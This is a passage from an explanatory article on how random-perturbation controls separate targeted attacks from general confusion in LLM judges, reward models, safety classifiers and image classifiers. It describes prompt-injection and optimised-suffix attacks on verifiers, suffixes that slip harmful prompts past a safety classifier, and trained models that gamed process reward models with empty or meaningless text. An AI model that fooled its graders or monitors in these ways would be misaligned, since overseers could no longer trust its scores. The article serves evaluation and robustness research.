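# Random-perturbation controls in adversarial evaluation: telling a targeted attack from general confusion

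## What the controls are meant to rule out

Adversarial evaluation tests a machine-learning system on inputs built to make it fail. A random-perturbation control is a second set of inputs for the same test. It alters the originals about as much as the adversarial set does, but without the adversary's design, for instance by using random text in place of a crafted phrase or shuffling the steps of an argument. Researchers then compare the failure rates. If the system does about as badly on both sets, the crafted inputs have shown little except that it handles unusual inputs poorly. The control serves the same purpose as a placebo in a drug trial, and it is hard to design for the same reason, because it has to match the adversarial set in everything except the feature being tested.

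### Verifiers and attacks on them

A verifier is any model that scores or accepts another system's output. In mathematics, hand-written rules can do the same job by comparing an answer with a known solution. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that more than 99% of the answers these rules accept are correct, but the rules also reject about 14% of correct answers, often because their format differs from the solution's. Models handle varied formats better, but attackers can exploit that flexibility.

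A reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a number, which developers often use to train another model. A process reward model, or PRM, scores each step of a chain of reasoning, and a rule then combines the step scores. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar et al., 2026) uses the last step's score for one PRM and the lowest step score for another, following each model's training objective. An LLM judge is a language model instructed to grade a single answer (pointwise judging) or choose between two (pairwise judging).

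An attack on a verifier changes the answer that the verifier reads. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, set out the usual assumptions. The attacker can insert anything anywhere in the submitted response but cannot change the judge's instructions or weights, and in pairwise judging never sees the rival answer. The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the verdict changes as the attacker wants. Maloyan, Ashinov and Namiot (2025), in *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks*, calculate it as the share of attempts in which the verdict flips to the answer containing the inserted text. Huang and colleagues count wrong answers that the verifier judges correct.

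For pointwise judging, Li and colleagues call an attack a success whenever the judge's score changes by more than a separate measure of the answer's quality does. A judge that merely fails to lower its score for a damaged answer therefore counts as fooled. On their translation task, one hand-written attack on the judge Llama-3.1-8B reached a success rate of 57% even though the judge's average score fell slightly. The 57% is hard to interpret without the rate that an arbitrary edit would reach under the same definition.

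Errors in a verifier do the most damage when its score is used to select another model's answers or to train that model. Selection is often done by best-of-n sampling, in which a system draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) uses n = 64. Suppose a verifier gave top marks to one bad answer in a hundred, at random. In a draw of 64 bad answers, at least one would get top marks about 47% of the time, and the system would select such an answer.

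Training applies even more pressure, and in two experiments it led to high rewards for bad answers, though neither experiment was meant as an attack. Tiwari and colleagues trained a small language model on competition problems using only a PRM's score as reward. With one PRM, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. With another, the reward hit its maximum within a hundred steps and accuracy fell to zero, because the model answered every problem with the same empty opening sentence. Huang and colleagues saw something similar with a verifier they had fine-tuned themselves, which had looked better than its predecessor on a fixed test set. After about 450 training iterations the reward surged, and the model being trained was submitting single characters or long runs of meaningless text.

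### Two explanations of the same success

When a model's meaningless text passes a verifier, the text may contain something specific that the verifier wrongly rewards, or any other nonsense might have passed too.

The first of these possibilities is targeted exploitation, in which the attack works because it uses a particular feature the verifier wrongly rewards. Wu and colleagues give a clear example from RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models. In its mathematics items, every preferred answer puts the result in a box, and every rejected answer puts it under a plain heading. Swapping the two formats without changing the mathematics could lower a reward model's accuracy from above 95% to 73%, because the model had been relying partly on the format to identify the preferred answer.

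Out-of-distribution confusion means errors that occur because the input is unlike the training data, whatever the specific change. Training determines how a verifier treats ordinary answers, but not how it treats unusual ones. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) cites earlier findings that reward models with the same training data can behave very differently on inputs unlike that data. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) draw nearly the same distinction between a targeted attack and general confusion in *EST-PRM*, which adds filler and reordering controls to a stress test of process reward models (PRMs).

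The explanations part ways on direction and on content. Exploitation should move verdicts the way the attacker wants and should fade when the particular words, format or order goes. Confusion should move verdicts both ways, spoiling good judgments of correct and incorrect answers alike, and should turn up under many unrelated edits. It also has a natural floor. A reward model that chose between two answers by coin toss would still be right half the time, yet Wu and colleagues found cases of accuracy well below that. Noise cannot do this on its own; something has to pull toward the wrong answer. (Some of their edits pull by design, for instance by adding a disparaging comment to the good code and an approving one to the bad.)

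Direction is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because a confused verifier may have a standing preference. Work on multiple-choice questions makes the point precisely. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, asked 41 language models the same questions with the options in every rotation, and proved that a common measure of bias toward certain letters is the product of two quantities:

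bias score = flip rate × positional skew

The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen option changes when the options are reordered. The positional skew measures how unevenly the answers to those questions are spread across the letters. Across models and benchmarks, the flip rate fell as accuracy rose (rank correlation −0.95) and was associated with uncertainty between the leading options, whereas the skew followed each model's general bias toward certain letters. A verifier could have a similar bias. Strange input may make it uncertain, and it may default to "accept" whenever it is uncertain. Every flip would then favor the attacker even though the attack did nothing to steer the verdict, and only a control can reveal the bias.

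The two explanations can both be true. A nonsense string found by an optimiser is unlike anything in the training data, and it may also be highly specific. The practical test is whether other nonsense strings of the same length, in the same position, work as well.

### A table of flips

Suppose a verifier reads 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers. Before any edit, it accepts 90 of the correct ones and 10 of the incorrect ones, so its accuracy is 90%. An experimenter appends an attack text to all 200 answers and, in a separate run, random tokens of the same length.

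| Change of verdict | Under the attack | Under the control |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, accepted → rejected | 2 | 21 |
| Correct answers, rejected → accepted | 8 | 3 |
| Incorrect answers, rejected → accepted | 42 | 21 |
| Incorrect answers, accepted → rejected | 0 | 3 |
| All flips | 52 | 48 |
| Flips toward acceptance | 50 | 24 |
| Flips toward rejection | 2 | 24 |
| Accuracy afterwards | 72% | 72% |

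Accuracy falls by the same 18 points in both columns. A reader who saw only that fall could not tell an attack that gets wrong answers accepted from a text that disrupts the verifier's judgment in general. The total number of flips is also similar, at 52 under the attack and 48 under the control. The columns differ in the direction of the flips. The attack causes 50 in one direction and 2 in the other, while the control causes 24 in each.

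Separating harmful flips from helpful ones can miss this too. *Are You Sure?* (2023), an experiment on challenging language models about their answers, computes one flip rate for answers that were initially right and another for those that were wrong. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a stress test of nine LLM judges, sorts flips into corrective ones, which move toward the true label, and corrupting ones, which move away. In the invented example, the attack corrupts 44 verdicts and corrects 8, while the control corrupts 42 and corrects 6. The counts are close because the verifier was mostly right before either perturbation, so most flips do harm whatever their cause. Identifying an attack requires checking whether verdicts moved toward the attacker's goal, which is different from whether they moved toward the truth.

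The example also shows why testing only on wrong answers, as many attack studies do, is not enough. The control's 21 wrong acceptances would look like a weaker attack, and the 21 correct answers it caused the judge to reject would be missed. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025), a study of short tokens that flip a judge's decision, partly addresses this. It measures how often each judge accepts the wrong answers with no token attached, and checks that the judge accepts the reference answers, which every judge did at least 96.3% of the time. But the second check shows only that the judge works on clean input. Measuring the token's effect on correct answers would require attaching it to them.

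### Attack success minus control success

The quantity of interest is the attack's success rate less the control's, on the same answers:

effect = attack success rate − control success rate

In the example, the verifier initially rejects 90 incorrect answers, which the attack then tries to get accepted. The attack flips 42 of them to accepted (47%) and random tokens flip 21 (23%), which leaves an effect of 23 points. Random text of the same length therefore accounts for half of the attack's apparent success. With only 90 answers, the estimate is imprecise. Treating the two runs as independent samples gives a 95% interval of about 10 to 37 points. Now suppose the verifier had a general bias toward accepting answers with added text, so that random tokens flipped 40 of the 90 to accepted and almost no accepted answers flipped to rejected. The attack would still flip 42, but the effect would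 shrink to 2 points.

*JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for how much the wording of instructions sways a judge, gives each item to the same judge four times, twice under one set of instructions and twice under a reworded set. Its main measure is the judge's agreement across wordings minus its agreement with itself under the same wording. The benchmark also documents that a judge that often disagrees with itself has less agreement to lose when the wording changes, and so shows a smaller gap. *JudgeSense* therefore reports results for judges whose self-agreement is below 0.90 but does not interpret them. Attack measurements have a similar limit. If a control already changes 60% of the answers, an attack can exceed it by at most 40 percentage points, so reports should give both rates as well as the difference.

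### The family of controls

No single control removes everything at once. Each keeps some properties of the attack and drops others.

| Control | What stays the same | What goes | What flips under it point to |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | The whole input | Nothing | Run-to-run noise |
| Neutral filler | Length and place of the added text | Any bearing on the verdict | Sensitivity to added text as such |
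| Random tokens of equal length | Length and place | Choice of tokens, fluency | Sensitivity to strange text |
| Shuffled attack text | The attack's own tokens, length and place | Their order | The vocabulary of the attack |
| Random reordering of steps | The steps of the answer | Their sequence | Reliance on position |
| Paraphrase | Meaning | Wording | Meaning, or a weakness that many wordings trigger |
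| Unoptimised version | The aim and kind of message | The search for the best wording | A message that works without search |

One control is to repeat the query unchanged, because verifiers do not always give the same verdict on the same input. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four LLM judges ten times each on identical inputs, with the sampling temperature at zero, a setting that should make the output repeatable. The main judge's verdicts flipped about 5% of the time. The rate ranged from 0.13% to 9.7% across judges, so a noise rate measured on one judge can't be used for another. Noise was also higher on close calls. Among items where the main judge's verdict ever changed, about 40% of verdicts flipped. An attack study that picks borderline cases, which flip easily, therefore has a higher noise rate to account for. One extra run does little to solve this. In *The Coin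 Flip Judge?* (2026), a majority vote needed 11 trials on average to match the 50-trial verdict with 95% probability.

*Jagged Judges* uses three such checks together as an empirical baseline: plain repetition, random strings of 64 characters, and the same two arguments in swapped order. Averaged over the three, the judges changed between 2% and 9% of their verdicts. When a user pushed back with scripted objections, they changed 25–71%. That gap is far too wide for noise to explain, but the comparison does not control for position or length, because the random strings went into the judge's instructions while the pushback arrived as new turns of conversation. It therefore leaves open how the judges would react to ten turns of irrelevant chatter.

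Where text is inserted can determine whether it has any effect. One of the process reward models that Tiwari and colleagues tested identifies the first wrong step, so text after that step cannot change the score, and the team had to insert its optimised tokens before the solution. Random tokens at the end of the solution would have had no effect because of their position, so that control would not have tested whether content mattered.

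The control also has to use the attack's measure of success, which here means measuring the reward with random tokens in place. The same team instead compared optimised with random tokens by the size of the high-reward region around each. For 100 tokens on the smallest PRM, the region was 2.2 times as large around the optimised tokens, which raised the reward on new problems from 0.305 to 0.924. On the PRM that looks for the first wrong step, the contrast in region size was even greater (1.57 against 0.42), but the optimised tokens slightly lowered the reward on new problems, so a large region evidently doesn't mean that the attack works.

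The controls for content work best as a ladder. Maloyan and colleagues appended random text of equal length to see whether extra text alone would sway their judges, shuffled the tokens of successful attacks to see whether order mattered, and tried hand-written appeals as an unoptimised baseline. With the first two of these and a no-change run, one can take an attack's success apart:

attack = (attack − shuffled) + (shuffled − random) + (random − no change) + no change

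Suppose the invented attack's 47% compares with 30% for its tokens shuffled, 23% for random tokens and 4% for no change. Then 17 points would be due to the order of the tokens, 7 to the choice of tokens, 19 to the presence of strange text and 4 to noise. These differences don't fully separate the causes, because a token may matter in one order and not in another, but they show how much of the result is specific to the attack. A control with unoptimised text tests whether the search helped. If that text did as well as the finished attack, the model's weakness would be to the message itself, and the optimiser would have added nothing. For a fair comparison, the control needs as many tries as the attack had.

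Reordering and paraphrase change the answer itself instead of adding to it. Tiwari and colleagues used paraphrase to estimate how much of their trained model's gain in reward came from style. On new problems, the untrained model's answers scored 0.246 on average and the trained model's scored 0.641. Rephrasing the trained model's answers while keeping the mathematics lowered their average to 0.472. The team attributes this drop of 0.169, or 43% of the gain, to style. Rephrasing apparently doesn't have this effect on every answer, because on ordinary solutions it changed the score from a larger PRM in the same family by only 0.02. The other 57% of the gain is not necessarily an improvement in reasoning. Accuracy on the training problems stayed near zero throughout, so the gain that remains after paraphrase may come from faults in content that the PRM also fails to catch.

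### Edits that leave the right verdict alone

This counting assumes that every edit is label-preserving, meaning that it doesn't change the correct verdict. Shihab and colleagues write this as Y(A(x)) = Y(x), where x is the original answer, A(x) is the edited answer, and Y is the true label, correct or incorrect. Under this condition, a change in the score can't be due to a change in correctness. Without it, an edit that repairs a wrong answer would count as a successful attack when the verifier rightly accepts it.

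The control must meet the same condition, which is easier to forget. If the control in the table had shuffled the steps of each answer, and 12 of the 21 correct answers that the verifier then rejected no longer made sense, the verifier would have been right to reject those 12. Only 9 of the rejections would be errors, and the verifier would be much less confused than the raw count implies. Shuffling is especially likely to make an answer invalid because a step may rely on an earlier one. In the stress test by Shihab and colleagues, human annotators found 11.3% of reorderings invalid, even though the reorderings were built to respect such dependencies. Random tokens can also violate the condition. A random number at the end of a wrong solution may happen to be the right answer, so *AdvJudge-Zero* drops every pairing in which the added token contains the reference answer.

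Some edits keep an answer correct but make it worse. Adding ten quotation marks to either side of a response doesn't change its meaning, but could fairly lower its score for style. Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by making the same kind of edit to both answers in a pair and checking only whether the ranking stays the same. If both have the same flaw, the better answer should still rank higher. This method suits pairwise comparisons and reward models. It doesn't help with a verifier that accepts or rejects a single answer, where the experimenter has to establish the true label of each edited answer.

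A verifier that hardly reacts to a control may be robust, or it may be insensitive to changes in general. Tiwari and colleagues found that rephrasing moved the average score of two PRMs by 0.02 or less, and that removing the question, leaving only the solution, lowered the average score of one of them by only 0.07. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a set of stress tests for LLM judges, therefore pairs edits that should leave the verdict unchanged, such as changes of layout, with edits that should reverse it.

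## Random noise compared with crafted noise, in images and in text

Researchers first used random controls on image classifiers, before language-model judges existed. The size of a change is easy to measure in images. An image is a list of numbers, so the difference between two images has a length, and an experimenter can compare a crafted change with a random one of exactly the same length. The results explain why searching for the worst change can be so much more effective than adding random noise, and why the size of that gap is little help in understanding the underlying weakness.

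### Changes of the same size

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and compared them with random noise. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, they searched for the smallest change that would make a network misread each digit. For one small network, an average change of 0.058 per pixel made it misread every training image. Gaussian noise of 0.1 per pixel, almost twice as large, caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 gave a 5% error rate. At 1.0, where people could hardly read the digits, the network's accuracy was still 51%.

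Noise also served as a baseline for transfer, meaning whether images crafted against one network fool another. Images crafted against a somewhat larger network fooled the small one 20.3% of the time, four times as often as noise of 0.3. The crafted changes averaged only 0.065, so their size can't explain the difference. Images crafted against the small network gave a heavily regularised linear classifier a similar error rate, 21.1%, but this isn't evidence of transfer because the classifier got 21.2% of the untouched training images wrong.

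*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used random noise as a control for a defence. The attack moves every pixel up or down by the same small amount ε, choosing the sign that increases the model's error. An ordinary network misread 89.4% of MNIST digits altered this way. Training on such images cut the rate to 17.9%, but training on images altered with random signs left it at 86.2%. The control is a very close match because every pixel moves by ε in both conditions and only the pattern of signs differs.

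In another experiment from the same paper, random input produced confident wrong answers nearly as well as a search did. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had used long evolutionary searches to produce meaningless images that networks classify with high confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues instead fed a network 10,000 images of pure noise, and it assigned some digit a probability above one half in 98.35% of cases.

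Random noise produced some wrong answers far more often than others. The network read 45.3% of the wrongly accepted noise images as 5s and none as 8s. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, a similar network never took noise for an airplane, but a single step along the gradient (the direction that most raises the "airplane" score) succeeded 24.7% of the time. Whether the search added anything therefore depends on whether success means any wrong answer or a particular one. The first network's skew toward 5s can also make confusion look like exploitation, because an attacker who wanted a 5 would often have succeeded with plain noise.

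### Why a random direction has to go so much further

The gap between crafted and random changes has a simple geometric cause. Take a linear classifier, which multiplies each of an image's d numbers by a weight, adds the results and decides by the sign of the total:

f(x) = w·x + b

The shortest way from an image x₀ to the decision boundary runs straight along the weight vector w. Its length is

r = |f(x₀)| / ‖w‖

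Now pick a random direction v of length 1 and move a distance t along it. The total changes by t‖w‖cos θ, where θ is the angle between v and w. Moving forwards or backwards along this line, the image reaches the boundary when

|t| = r / |cos θ|

It remains to find the typical size of cos θ. Rotate the axes so that w lies along the first one. Then cos θ is simply the first coordinate of v. The squares of the d coordinates of v add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/d. A typical cos θ is therefore about 1/√d, and

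|t| ≈ √d × r

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, and the square root of that is about 388. If the best change has length 1, a typical random one needs a length of about 388 to have the same effect. In so many dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and the best one is very nearly normally distributed, so half of all random directions need more than 575 times the best length, and only about one in 10,000 needs less than 100 times.

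Goodfellow and colleagues' attack follows the same rule. If all n weights have the same size m, the crafted signs shift the weighted sum by ε × m × n, whereas random signs mostly cancel and shift it by only about ε × m × √n. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, the crafted pattern therefore produces a shift about 28 times as large.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) had already compared the two kinds of noise for linear classifiers. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) then proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that the √d rule also holds for curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extended the analysis to other kinds of noise, such as noise that alters only a few pixels.

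The 2016 paper also covers partly random attacks, in which the attacker can search freely among combinations of m randomly chosen directions. The perturbation must then be about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest one found by searching all d dimensions, or ten times as long when m is 1% of d. Fawzi and colleagues tested this prediction on networks for three image sets. With m ranging from d down to d/100, the average length needed was within 10% of the prediction. On a 224 by 224 image, searching among combinations of just ten random directions cuts the factor from 388 to about 123. An experimenter who tunes a "random" control, or keeps the best of several, has turned it into a weak attack.

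### Noise errors and the nearby boundary

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) started from the errors that ordinary noise causes and argued that crafted images exploit weaknesses that noise also exposes, although the √d rule might suggest otherwise.

Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in an image. Only the part of the noise that points along w can carry the image across a flat boundary, and that part also has standard deviation σ, however many dimensions there are. If the boundary is at distance D, noise crosses it with probability Φ(−D/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Setting this equal to the error rate and solving for D gives the formula

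distance = −σΦ⁻¹(error rate)

Take an error rate of 1% and σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, the nearest error is at a distance of about 0.23. The noise itself is far longer. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so a typical noise vector has length 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54. A classifier that gets 99% of such noisy images right must still have an error about 24 times closer than the noise. The distance grows very slowly as the error rate falls:

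| Error rate under noise (σ = 0.1) | Distance to the nearest error | Typical noise length divided by that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | 43 |
| 1% | 0.23 | 24 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 | 18 |
| One in a million | 0.48 | 12 |
| One in a billion | 0.60 | 9 |

Real networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced 1% errors, then searched for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the prediction. One network classified 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. The formula predicted that the nearest poodle error would be at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. A search that allowed any wrong class found another animal at 0.024, so the noise rate for one kind of error was a poor predictor of how close other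 errors were.

A theorem supports part of the argument for a boundary of any shape. If noise causes errors at a rate below one half, at least half of the noisy images are no farther from an error than the distance the formula gives. The theorem applies only to the noisy images, not to the clean original. Ford and colleagues also found an exception to the wider pattern, an MNIST network trained on adversarial images that resisted small crafted changes without getting any better at handling noise.

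This bears on an early disagreement about where adversarial examples lie in image space. Szegedy and colleagues described them as low-probability "pockets" that are hard to find by random sampling. Goodfellow and colleagues thought they filled broad regions, which an image enters when moved far enough in any direction that has a positive dot product with the gradient. When Ford and colleagues plotted slices of image space, an error found by noise and one found by search lay in the same connected region, and the one found by search was unusual only in being closer to the original image.

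A low error rate under random noise therefore shows that the search found something rare, but not what it found. With a linear classifier on large images, an attack can succeed every time while noise of the same length almost never does, and the explanation may be only that the image was near a boundary. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a simple classifier that tells 3s from 7s. Their crafted pattern consists of the signs of the classifier's weights, and it raises the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The attack is highly specific to the model, yet the pattern doesn't look related to 3s and 7s.

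Comparison with random suffixes has the same limit for verifiers. An optimised suffix that far outperforms random ones may exploit a feature that someone could name and fix, or it may be one of many small changes that cross a nearby threshold. Distinguishing these cases requires the other controls, such as shuffling and paraphrase.

### Random search as a check on the attack

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide for people who test defences, uses random noise for a different purpose. The concern there is that an attack may fail only because the defence has disturbed the gradient the attack follows, a problem known as gradient masking, while the model's errors remain.

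The guide suggests trying at least 10,000 random changes of the permitted size on each example and checking that they succeed less often than an attack with full access to the model. It also describes a more thorough search that uses a few hundred thousand samples on each of about a hundred images, starting far from the original and moving closer after every success. If random search finds errors that the gradient attack missed, the gradient attack needs fixing. Ford and colleagues used Gaussian noise to test several published defences whose apparent success other researchers had already traced to gradient masking, and found that none of them improved accuracy under the noise.

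Finding no errors with random noise is much weaker evidence. *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) sampled 100,000 random points around each image on which its gradient attack had failed. It found no errors and counted this as one of five signs that its defence did not mask gradients. But suppose a linear classifier has 3,072 inputs and weights of equal size, and the best attack needs only a tenth of the permitted change. A uniformly random point within the limit would have to shift the classifier's output by more than nine standard deviations to cross the boundary, so 100,000 samples would almost certainly miss an error that a working attack finds easily.

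Carlini and colleagues note that if a system fails once in a billion random inputs, a million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. They list the random-noise test among checks that matter only for some evaluations, and warn that their checklist as a whole is neither necessary nor sufficient.

Anyone attacking a verifier can use the same check. If optimised text does no better than random text, the verifier may be confused by any strange input, or the optimiser may not be working. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying a new attack on models known or built to be weak. If the optimiser succeeds on those models but still can't beat random text on the verifier, the result is much stronger evidence of general confusion.

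### Random tokens in the same positions

Text has no counterpart to a faint change in every pixel, because replacing a token replaces it completely. Experimenters instead match the number and position of the edits, both in tests of classifiers and in tests of reward models with random-token baselines. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) matched them one token at a time, testing four versions of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models on 300 text passages. The edits targeted the model's ability to predict the text, rather than a verdict. The researchers measured this ability by negative log-likelihood (NLL), which rises as prediction gets worse.

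The attack picks positions at random. At each one it uses the gradient to list the 50 replacement tokens likely to do the most damage, tries them all, and keeps the worst one if it raises the NLL. For every replacement that the attack keeps, the control puts a randomly drawn token in the same position. Chan and colleagues also measured output divergence, which is how much the text that the model goes on to write differs from what it writes after the clean passage. For the smallest GPT-2, whose NLL on clean text was 3.92, the results were:

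| Measure and share of tokens attacked | Random tokens | Attack | Random effect as a share of the attack's |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLL, 5% | 4.81 | 5.38 | 61% |
| NLL, 30% | 8.52 | 11.03 | 65% |
| Output divergence, 5% | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% |
| Output divergence, 30% | 0.57 | 0.64 | 89% |

The attack did more damage than the control on both measures, at both rates and in all six models. So the choice of token matters, as Chan and colleagues conclude. But most of the damage in this model came from having any wrong token in that position.

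The control also tried only one token per position, while the attack tried 50. In a separate run at the 30% rate, Chan and colleagues varied the number of candidate tokens the attack could try per position. The NLL was 8.91 with one candidate, only 0.39 above the random control, and 11.65 with 100. Most of the attack's advantage thus appeared only when it could try many tokens, though the comparison is rough because an attack with one candidate may keep fewer of its edits. A control that tried 50 random tokens in each position and kept the most damaging one would show how much the gradient contributes beyond repeated trying.

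Other random edits in the study were milder. At the 30% rate, shuffling a stretch of tokens raised the NLL to only 6.02, and swapping words for synonyms raised it to 5.43. The attack's effect on NLL was more than three times as large as that of shuffling, but about one and a half times as large as that of random tokens. Random character replacement produced more output divergence than the attack, at 0.88 against 0.64. This comparison is not fair, since changing 30% of characters damages most words, but it shows that an attack optimised for one measure need not look strong on another.

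### Random suffixes and a second classifier

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, compared optimised and random suffixes on classifiers that screen prompts for harmful content. Most of the paper concerns detectors that raise an alarm when the distribution of a classifier's scores shifts. Such a detector can easily miss a successful attack on its own classifier, because the attacked prompts receive the same low scores as safe ones. For the suffix comparison, Leong instead compared the targeted classifier's scores with those of a second classifier that the attacker had not targeted. This method raises an alarm when the two scores differ by more than they do on 95% of clean inputs.

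The target was DeBERTa, a small language model fine-tuned as a safety classifier. A gradient-guided search looked for 20-token suffixes that would make it score 100 prompts as safe. 49 prompts ended with a safe score, including two that had scored safe before the search. On those 49, DeBERTa's disagreement with the classifier Llama Guard 3 exceeded the alarm threshold 37 times (75.5%) with the crafted suffixes and 6 times (12.2%) with random 20-token suffixes. The 95% interval for the random suffixes is 5.7% to 24.2%, and its lower end is close to the 5% of clean inputs that exceed the threshold by design.

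The two suffixes have the same length and position, so neither length nor position explains the gap, but the way the prompts were chosen explains some of it. All 49 were chosen because DeBERTa scored them as safe under attack, so the two models disagreed whenever Llama Guard's score stayed high. The random suffixes were not selected this way. The alarm also measures the attack only indirectly. A direct control would add random suffixes to all 100 prompts and count how often DeBERTa's verdict changed, ideally with as many tries per prompt as the optimiser used.

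Leong then repeated the comparison for all six pairs of four classifiers. Optimised and random suffixes differed significantly only in the three pairs that included DeBERTa (p ≤ 0.0023). In the other three, p-values ranged from 0.32 to 0.86. A targeted attack should produce this pattern. If optimised suffixes were simply more confusing than random ones, they should also have increased disagreement among the other classifiers. The evidence is not conclusive, because the other classifiers might all have been confused in the same direction, which would leave their disagreement unchanged, and 49 prompts are too few to rule out small effects.

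A direct transfer test supports the same conclusion. Leong took 50 suffixes that had changed DeBERTa's verdict and tried them on Llama Guard. None changed its verdict, although some lowered its score, for example from about 0.99 to 0.81. In Szegedy and colleagues' experiments, altered digits that fooled one network also fooled a similar one about one time in five. But in Leong's tests, DeBERTa disagreed most strongly with Text-Moderation, even though that classifier has the same architecture and size and a different training history. The suffixes therefore seem to have exploited something in DeBERTa's particular weights.

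## A stress test of step-by-step reward models with filler and reordering

In *EST-PRM*, Shihab and colleagues tested process reward models (PRMs) with ordinary sentences, unlike Leong's suffixes, which were token strings chosen by an optimiser. They repeated a solution's steps, reordered them or made them sound more confident, none of which should affect whether the solution is correct. On one PRM, repetition and reordering each weakened the link between score and correctness more than ten times as much as neutral filler did. The team concluded that structured edits do much more damage than unstructured text. However, that conclusion rests on only one result for filler, and the link between score and correctness can weaken whether a PRM is being exploited or is just confused.

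### The edits and the controls

Shihab and colleagues started with 5,000 chains of reasoning: 2,000 from MATH-500 (500 competition problems), 2,000 from GSM8K (school word problems) and 1,000 from PRMBench, a test set for PRMs. A language model wrote solutions step by step. To produce wrong solutions, it changed one step near the middle and carried the mistake through to the final answer in the same style as the original. The researchers dropped chains that were invalid or that their software could not parse, which left 4,687.

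They made three kinds of edit. The first, which they call step inflation, inserts sentences that restate what the solution has already established. Another opens every step with a phrase that presents it as obvious or well known. Reordering is more involved. A program tracks where the solution defines each variable and where it uses it, so that no step moves ahead of something it needs. Within those limits, the program reverses the steps, or moves the step with the highest PRM score to the front or to the back. In the paper's example, the steps are

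a = 2 × 3 = 6

b = 5 − 1 = 4

a + b = 10

Here a and b can trade places, but the sum has to stay last.

Moving the highest-scoring step is the only edit that uses the PRM's scores. The others follow fixed recipes, and no edit uses an optimiser that tries many versions and keeps the best.

The stress test has two perturbation controls, neutral filler and random reordering that ignores dependencies. Shihab and colleagues report the filler's effect on one PRM, Math-Shepherd, and give no figure for random reordering. They also use "control" for Llama-3-8B, a language model prompted to act as a strict reviewer and answer 1 if every step is right and 0 if any is wrong. This critic allows a comparison between kinds of verifier, but it can't show whether an edit worked because of its design.

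### Two measures and two theorems

Shihab and colleagues take the mean of the step scores as the score of the whole chain. Their main measure, correlation collapse, is the amount by which an edit lowers the correlation between that score and correctness:

Δρ = ρ(S(x), Y) − ρ(S(A(x)), Y)

S(x) is the score of the original chain, and S(A(x)) is the score after the edit. Y is 1 for a correct chain and 0 for a wrong one. ρ is the Pearson correlation, which is 0 if score and correctness have no linear relation and 1 if they have a perfect positive one. The other measure, the score-inflation rate, is the share of chains whose score rises by more than 10% of its original value.

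Two theorems describe how the edits could affect these measures. The result for restated steps follows from the arithmetic of a mean. Suppose a chain has n steps with an average score of S, and an experimenter inserts k sentences with an average score of r. If the original steps keep their scores, the new average is (nS + kr)/(n + k). Subtracting S gives the change:

change in score = k/(n + k) × (r − S)

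The score therefore rises only if the inserted sentences score higher on average than the original steps. For example, four steps with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5 average 0.6. Adding four restatements that each score 0.8 raises the average to 0.7, a 17% increase, so the chain counts as inflated even though the bad step still scores 0.1.

Combining the scores differently would have prevented this. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), which introduced that PRM, uses the lowest step score as the solution's score. Inserting sentences can't raise the lowest score unless it changes how the PRM scores the original steps. Some of the inflation in *EST-PRM* may therefore come from averaging, and a user who took the lowest score instead would not see that part.

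The theorem for reordering treats the edit as noise. Suppose it adds to each chain's score a random amount ε that is unrelated to the original score and to correctness. The covariance between score and correctness then stays the same, because ε contributes nothing to it:

Cov(S + ε, Y) = Cov(S, Y)

The variance of the score grows:

Var(S + ε) = Var(S) + Var(ε)

A correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, so

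new correlation = old correlation / √(1 + Var(ε)/Var(S))

Any noise lowers the correlation, and enough noise brings it close to zero. But the noise term, ε, has no preferred direction and does not favour any kind of answer. The theorem describes a PRM that is confused by reordering, but the paper applies it to an edit it calls an attack.

The same reasoning covers part of the restatement result. If the PRM gave every inserted sentence the same score and every chain grew by the same proportion, the new scores would be a linear function of the old ones and the correlation would not change. The correlation can therefore fall only if chains differ in how the PRM scores the inserted sentences or in how much the insertions dilute the original steps, and those differences may be unrelated to correctness.

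### Results by model

The table gives the fall in correlation under each edit, with the inflation rate in brackets.

| Verifier | Correlation before | Restated steps | Reordering | Confidence phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128 (22.4%) | 0.152 (32.8%) | 0.011 (6.5%) |
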